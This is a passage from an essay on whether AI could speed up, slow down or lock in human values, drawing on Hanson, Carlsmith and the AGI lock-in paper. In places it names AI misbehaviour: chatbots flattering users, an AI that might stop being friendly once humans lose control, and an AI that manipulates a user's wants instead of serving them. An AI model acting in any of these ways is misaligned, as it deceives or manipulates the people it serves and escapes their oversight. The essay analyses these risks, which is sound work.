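In their model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements and tells the AI her current estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. Each person treats the result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own earlier estimate, so she counts the same measurements twice. She then reports a more confident estimate to the AI, which counts those measurements again.

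Suppose *n* people use the AI, which gives weight *a* to each person's estimate, while each person gives weight *u* to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

*n* × *a* × *u* > 1

This product is the factor by which each piece of evidence grows or shrinks every time it goes round the loop. When it is above 1, the earliest measurements count for more and more, and new ones can no longer correct them. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1. In simulations, the groups found the right answer when the product was 0.9, but all 15 groups settled on a wrong one when it was 1.1.

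With hundreds of millions of users, the condition seems easy to meet if *a* stays the same as *n* grows, but that is unlikely. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, *a* would be 1/*n* and the product would be *u*. The group would then get stuck only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust usually shrinks as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

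The model is also about what people believe when there is a right answer, such as a distance or a date. Many disagreements about values may have no right answer, and nobody measures kindness in the way the model requires. A similar loop could still entrench a value, but this model doesn't show that it would.

The team also ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents that held opinions on four topics from Reddit, including whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarized all their opinions. Their opinions changed a great deal before settling, and after 200 rounds they were clustered near one extreme. But the agents were all copies of one model, with instructions on how far to trust the authority, and people are more varied and more stubborn.

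The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5, so there was no general decline.

They also checked whether the trend in variety bent suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two were statistically convincing.

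Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The conversations show what people asked about, which may have little to do with what they value. A student who asks about euthanasia for an essay and then spends a month asking about spreadsheets may not have changed her view of euthanasia.

### What would speed change up or slow it down

AI is most likely to speed up changes in values when it brings people something new to them, such as facts, a campaigner's aims or a company's idea of good behaviour. Most of the effect of one conversation fades, so the influence would probably have to be frequent. It would also have to keep pushing in the same direction. If both sides of a dispute use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out, but a bias shared by all the leading models would not. The shift towards personal focus with three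 companies' chatbots could be an early sign of such a bias.

AI is most likely to slow change when it learns mainly from what its users already think, updates slowly and replaces other sources of advice. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could slow change in one person. A model that learns from text written with its predecessors could slow it across a whole population, perhaps after a burst of change as people converge. Whether AI slows or speeds change depends partly on design, since a company can decide what its assistant remembers and whether it raises objections.

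Only a study lasting several years could show how these effects balance out. So many people use chatbots that a long experiment could hardly keep half its participants from using them, but it could randomly assign participants to different kinds. One chatbot might remember the user's views, another might forget them after each conversation, and a third might regularly offer opposing considerations. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which would let researchers outside AI companies run such an experiment.

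The researchers would need to measure values before the study and every few months afterwards, on days when participants had not just used a chatbot. They should also record behaviour, such as giving to charity or caring for relatives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need roughly 1,600 people in each, compared with 50 in Rahman's experiment. If the groups' values moved steadily apart, that would mean the effects of conversations add up over time. If the group whose assistants stored their views changed least after a war or a recession, that would support the idea that assistants keep people closer to their past views.

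Even this study could miss an effect common to all chatbots. All the groups would shift together, and the researchers could not distinguish that shift from other changes over the same years. Comparing the groups with people who rarely use AI would help only a little, because AI could still influence those people through friends, teachers and newspapers that use it.

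## Copied minds and AI successors

Chatbots influence living people, but the values that guide the world could also change if other kinds of mind take over most of the work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that these minds are emulations, or ems, made by scanning the cells and connections of a particular human brain. An em starts with that person's memories and values.

Ems are a useful test of the idea of a human core because they keep the human brain and change almost everything else. They live mostly in virtual reality, never fall ill, eat only if they want to, and reproduce by copying. If a bias towards some value comes from the brain's wiring, ems should have it too.

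Hanson doesn't claim to know that any of this will happen. *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch's interview with him, reports that he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The order of events he predicted already looks wrong. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems arrived, but language models already do much office work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Much of his reasoning about speed, copying and selection would still apply to any mind that runs on a computer.

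### A year that lasts a thousand years

A computer can run the same em at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience about a thousand years in each calendar year. In the book's *Introduction*, he guesses that the economy would double about once a month, and that the era might last only a year or two before something stranger followed. The table shows how long a month and a year would seem to different minds.

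| Mind | Experience in one calendar year | Experience while the economy doubles once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retired em at a thousandth of human speed | 9 hours | 44 minutes |
| Human | 1 year | 1 month |
| Typical em | 1,000 years | 83 years |
| Em at a million times human speed | 1 million years | 83,000 years |

Suppose Hanson is right that culture keeps pace with the economy, and each economic doubling brings as much cultural change as one did when doublings took 15 years. Twelve doublings in one calendar year would then bring 180 years' worth of change. A human living off her investments would see values change 180 times as fast as they do now. A typical em would experience a thousand years in that calendar year, so it would see values change at less than a fifth of today's pace. Hanson expects the em world to seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours does to us.

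Whether change accelerates therefore depends on whose time we measure. Hanson doubts that calendar time should matter, which is reasonable if the worry is that change will be too hasty, since ems would have 83 years per doubling to notice a new norm and argue about it. But humans would have only a month per doubling to object, so calendar time matters to anyone who has to share a world with faster minds. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson admits that older minds could not count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brought a thousand years of change.

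AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems as one ten-billionth of human speed. A mind that had run at that speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

Speed alone doesn't change how far values can go. In the opening section's model, a bias keeps random drift within a limited range, and values nearly fill that range after about ten generations. Typical ems would go through ten 30-year generations in less than four months of calendar time. Human observers would see em values move quickly away from their own. If the emulated brains had kept their bias, those values would then stop getting further away.

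### Copies of a thousand people

Cohort replacement would work differently among ems because they would mostly reproduce by copying experienced adults. Hanson expects em children to be rare. A new copy would arrive with its opinions already formed, so the population could double every month while hardly anyone grew up in new circumstances. Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and retire, but an employer could replace them with copies of the same people saved at a younger age.

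Selection would probably change values more. Hanson expects competition to fill most jobs with copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to them. He thinks the copies would be workaholics, as able as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and would more often be married and religious than people today.

A rough calculation suggests that choosing which people to copy could shift values a long way. Suppose that suitability for em work follows a bell curve and that employers can choose from all eight billion people. The best thousand would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Any value with a correlation of just 0.2 with suitability would then shift by about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly as far as American opinion on same-sex marriage moved in 26 years. If only a million people volunteered for scanning, the shift would be about 0.7. Embryo selection would produce a shift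 of 0.23 per generation, even on generous assumptions. Copying works so much faster because it selects a tiny fraction of people and reproduces everything about them, including what they have learned. The shift could happen without anyone changing their mind, and with ems holding only values that some humans already hold.

Hanson also expects values to change because ems would be poor. Cheap copying would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. He believes that forager values come naturally to humans, and that farming societies made people work hard and obey through religion and pressure to conform. Wealth weakened that pressure, so people in rich countries have moved back towards forager values. Poor ems would move back towards farmer values. They would care more about honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and less about leisure, sharing and variety, although their attitudes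 to sex would stay relaxed.

Econlib (2016) objects that there is almost no correlation between income and conservatism. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Hanson compares whole nations and eras, and he denies that wealth is the main reason some individuals are more liberal than others. Surveys of whole countries only partly support him, though, because views on the importance of hard work moved in opposite directions in Hong Kong and Canada as both got richer.

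Hanson thinks rich people resist social pressure because they have less reason to fear the dangers that give it force. His ems would be poor, earning only subsistence wages, but they would face no hunger, pain or disease, so they might resist it too.

The most startling change would be in attitudes to death. Hanson expects ems to split off copies, called "spurs", that work for a few hours and then end. An em would see this as choosing not to remember an afternoon rather than as dying, though many people today would call it killing. Whether ems would still value staying alive depends on how abstractly we describe that value. Ending a spur is compatible with wanting someone with the same memories and character to carry on, but not with wanting this particular stream of experience to continue. Selection would favour the first attitude, because a worker who refuses to end copies costs more to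 employ.

Hanson expects direct editing to change copied minds less. Because brains are so complicated, he allows for about a thousand useful tweaks but no wholesale redesign. He thinks editing might weaken the inclination towards art, sex or parenting but probably wouldn't remove any major human capacity. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals. This comes close to accepting a human core, although one that lasts because engineers can't easily remove it.

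Humans might try to keep em values close to their own. The same Econlib review argues that humans would remain extremely rich and ultimately in charge because they would own the assets. A second Econlib post objects that only about 2% of the book is about humans. Hanson expects human wealth to grow quickly but to fall as a share of the total. If so, human owners could afford more over time but would have less influence over which minds get copied.

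### Minds that want descendants

Selection among copied minds would continue beyond the first year or two. In *On Evolved Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that in a varied and changing world, minds that know they want descendants will eventually replace the others. Evolution favours whatever makes creatures leave more descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand, which can fail when circumstances change, as it did with contraception. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any circumstances. Hanson calls this outcome one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

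He thinks it applies to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at influencing the government, but they would want influence as a means to having descendants. He also doesn't think a person wins by spreading only part of their behaviour. Someone who makes purple more popular has gained nothing in evolutionary terms if the rest of what made them promote purple dies out.

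The argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour to motive. Selection acts only on what a mind does. An em that is copied because it loves accounting leaves as many descendants as one that does accounting in order to be copied. The second has an advantage only when the world changes so much that loving accounting no longer gets an em copied. But Hanson describes an early em world that would seem unusually stable to its inhabitants, so the desire to be copied would be less likely to evolve there.

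People may also control which AI systems reproduce. A comment under Hanson's post on Yudkowsky and Soares quotes an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs have puppies. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they mostly want cooperative ones. Hanson could answer that pleasing the breeder is only another way to leave descendants. Dogs are friendly without knowing this, but a clever AI might know it and could then stop being friendly once it no longer depended on people. Boudry's comparison is therefore reassuring only while humans keep control.

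In a comment on Overcoming Bias written with an AI's help, Mike Randolph raises another objection. He compares selection to a river that cuts a canyon, giving it "a shape, not an aim". AI systems would also change the markets and habits that select them, so there may be no fixed target for them to adapt to. This is a good reason to doubt detailed predictions, but it doesn't refute the general one, because a mind that wanted descendants for their own sake could keep adjusting as the target moved.

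Hanson allows that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the values that maximise reproduction might also achieve something else people care about. But he doubts that this would last. The only real escape he sees is for a strong government over the whole civilisation to stop evolution, or nearly stop it, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot.

He has recently come to see selection among AIs as a remedy for cultural drift. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that people may let capitalism govern AIs more fully than they let it govern humans, and that competition for profit could then keep AI cultures adaptive. In *AI is Acceleration* he adds that selection among AIs or ems working for subsistence wages could bring this about sooner. But most humans could still dislike an AI culture that was good at making profits.

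### How human are the first AIs?

Ems would start with human values because they are copies of humans. Hanson expects other early AIs to be humanlike because companies will build them to fill human jobs. He expects AIs to keep a human inheritance even after they dominate the economy and drift away from humans. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he predicts that humanity's AI descendants will differ from the AIs of an alien civilisation as much as humans now differ from the biological aliens who built those AIs.

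Experiments with chatbots give some support to the first half of this forecast. The models learned from human writing, and their output is recognisably human. It even reflects particular cultures, as when GPT-4o suggested Christmas to Indian writers. The models also flatter their users, as people often do.

But those experiments measured text and its effects on users, not what a model would pursue if it could act freely. A model can write what a caring person would write without caring. To find out whether a model holds a value, researchers would need to check whether it makes the same choice when they reword the question, give it a different character to play, or let it act instead of talk.

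Readers who commented on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* disagree about whether AIs that imitate humans will keep human values. One thinks imitating humans seems to be working so far, and that it will stay tied to human values while humans are a large part of the economy. Another calls language models "untrustworthy alien-brained imitators" that form no attachments and can suddenly become the opposite of what they seemed. This reader thinks children usually turn out well because the human brain limits what they can learn from their upbringing, and that an AI without those limits could learn something quite different from the same lessons. Garfinkel makes a similar point about biological biases.

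They also differ over how well we can predict what a mind will want from how it was trained. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or artificial sweeteners. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's reply to them, thinks such tastes were predictable, because evolution gave humans a rough detector for sugar that would also respond to a good imitation. Erich Grunewald answers that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasticism. Both points are fair. If Lieder is right about detectors, we may be able to guess which imitations of a good result will satisfy an AI trained for a human job, but it is much harder to guess what pursuits it would take up in its spare time.

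The second half of the forecast, on drift, concerns a time when AIs dominate the economy, so nobody can test it yet. So far, the process looks more like breeding, because companies decide when AI habits change. Those habits can change faster than human ones, as happened with "delve".

### Carlsmith's replies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Hanson in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a human can.) He thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values similar to humans' because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. An employee can be punctual, polite and productive without sharing any of his employer's values.

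Hanson also relies on law and competition to keep the peace. He argues that AIs or ems would protect human property because they would use the same institutions to protect their own. Carlsmith doubts that laws would restrain AIs that held most of the physical power. History gives his doubt some support, since slave societies had elaborate property law but denied some people its protection.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much modern values would horrify ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers if they had time to reflect. The history of slavery only partly supports Carlsmith's view, since people who agreed that slavery was bad might still have refused to free their own slaves.

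Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad the Greeks failed to make us more Greek. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad nobody had steered history away from them. He thinks a better question is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't controlled us. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this argument, because he thinks reason had little to do with the change in values and that the Greeks would hate the result even on reflection. On his account, we should expect to hate our descendants' values even after fully understanding them, and it is unclear why we should then accept them.

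Carlsmith draws the opposite conclusion. If drift would leave a future with nothing we could value, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over it. He says this need not involve brainwashing anyone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Control could also leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, rather than freezing today's opinions.

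Carlsmith is nevertheless uneasy about where this leads, and he explains why in his next essay. Yudkowsky argues that value is "fragile", meaning that a powerful mind whose goals differ slightly from the right ones would create a future worth almost nothing. A mind that lacked only the human dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect experience forever. But humans differ from one another too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless bliss in a simulation, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. If small differences ruin everything, each person has reason to fear a future designed by anyone else, or even by her own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that she should trust only her present self.

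Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and the premise about fragility is open to question. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If the first person picks the best of a million futures by her own ratings, it will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average for her and 4.4 for the second person, so he loses very little. Value is fragile only if they agree much less about extreme futures that neither has ever had to judge. They might, since moral theories that agree about theft and charity recommend very different things for a whole universe. But Carlsmith notes that anyone who makes the argument has to say much more about when and why such disagreement arises.

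Hanson has a more practical reason to fear control over change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance. He thinks the public in effect voted against nuclear power fifty years ago because it could picture a nuclear future unusually vividly. If people could foresee and veto every change, progress might stop.

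A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* suggests delaying large changes in values until people can better judge which ones are desirable. The commenter points out that ten years of thought, or many more, would be a small part of a future that could last a billion years. This is an attractive compromise, but a government strong enough to enforce the delay might be reluctant to end it.

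### Copies that don't fade

Such a government could also try to keep its values permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make this technically possible. They think people could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

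Past regimes could not do this. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that used to bring them down:

- foreign intervention
- ageing and death
- technological or social changes that favoured new values
- rebellion from within

A ruler's children may not share his convictions, and the meaning of his teaching shifts a little each time someone passes it on. If each generation passed on 99% of a doctrine correctly, only 37% would be left after a hundred generations. But AI officials need not die, and a computer can copy their instructions exactly.

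Digital storage also develops errors, but *Weak point in “most important century”* explains the standard remedy, which is to keep several copies and use them to undo any change. Suppose a file of a billion bits describes a regime's values, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and sets each bit to the value most of them have. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two of them in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for any given bit.

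| Copies | Average number of errors that get through |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 a year |
| 3 | 1 in 330 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 trillion years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so a regime would have to store them far apart. Hanson expects employers to use saved copies of whole minds in a similar way, replacing depressed or lovesick ems with versions saved before the trouble began. A regime could do the same with officials who developed doubts.

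Preserving a text doesn't preserve what people take it to mean, though. The US constitution still bans "cruel and unusual" punishments in the same words, but courts now apply the ban to punishments that its drafters accepted. *AGI and Lock-In* treats the interpretation of goals and the loyalty of the AIs that carry them out as separate problems. A regime might settle questions of interpretation by storing its founders' minds and waking a copy whenever a dispute arose. But somebody would still have to decide how to describe the new situation to a founder whose knowledge could be a million years out of date.

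The post on lock-in comes from the blog Cold Takes, whose author argues that this could be the most important century in history. He considers lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument and mentions criticism of it on Hanson's blog.

The main argument against lock-in is that competition would keep changing values. A patient mind with any goal could behave exactly like its most successful rivals and spend its winnings on the goal later, but it would have to check that each copy and successor still shared the goal. A rival that accepted any successful successor could skip these checks. If the checks made the careful mind grow 5% more slowly, its resources would halve relative to its rival's with every twenty doublings of the rival's resources, which would take less than two years in an economy that doubles monthly. Over time, minds that tolerated changes in their goals would come to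 own nearly everything.

Error correction can't prevent this, because the careful mind loses influence even though its values stay intact. Lock-in therefore requires an end to serious competition, at least over who controls the world. Hanson agrees that a civilisation-wide government could stop evolution, at least until it met aliens. He disagrees with believers in lock-in mainly about how likely such a government is and how well it would last. If one power, or an alliance that enforced an agreement, gained a permanent lead, digital copying would make its values far more durable than any in history. Otherwise drift and selection would continue, possibly at a thousand times the human pace.

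### Serving values that the server can change

AI built to serve whatever humans value could also change what they value. Some people hope such AI would avoid both drift and lock-in. But suppose its task is to close the gap between what a woman has and what she wants, and she has a small flat but wants a house. The AI could build the house for £300,000 or, much more cheaply, spend a few evenings persuading her to prefer a small flat.

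Forbidding the AI to change anyone's wants would rule out too much. Patients take semaglutide in order to want less food. People's wants also change when a teacher introduces them to music or a friend points out a cruel habit. Any AI that people talk to every day will influence them to some extent, even if it tries to stay neutral, like the chatbots in the experiment with personal dilemmas.

One possible target is the values people held at some date before AI had much influence. This would stop the AI from talking the woman out of her house, but it would tie her grandchildren to opinions formed before anyone had met an em. Another target is the values people would have had if AI had never influenced them. After a few decades, nobody could say what those were, since AI would have affected people's schools, jobs and friendships.

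A more promising target is changes that people would endorse on reflection. William MacAskill favours something like this, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. He would have AIs help users reflect on their own values and consider the consequences for others, instead of promoting a particular moral view. As with Plato's imaginary visit, what people endorse could depend on who chooses the facts and arguments they consider, and an AI helping them reflect would often make that choice.

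Consent at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each generation approves of moving its values one unit but would reject a move of ten. After fifty generations, values would be fifty units from where they started. Each generation would have agreed to its own change, but the first would have rejected the end result. Among typical ems, fifty generations of 30 years would pass in eighteen months.

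Copied minds would at least allow a fairer test of a single change in values. Engineers could make two copies of a willing em, edit the values of one and leave the other alone. After a few subjective years, the copies could compare their lives and each say whether it would choose the edit. The unedited copy could speak for the original, whereas no ancient Greek is alive to judge how values have changed since. If the two copies still disagreed, somebody would have to decide which of them the AI should serve.
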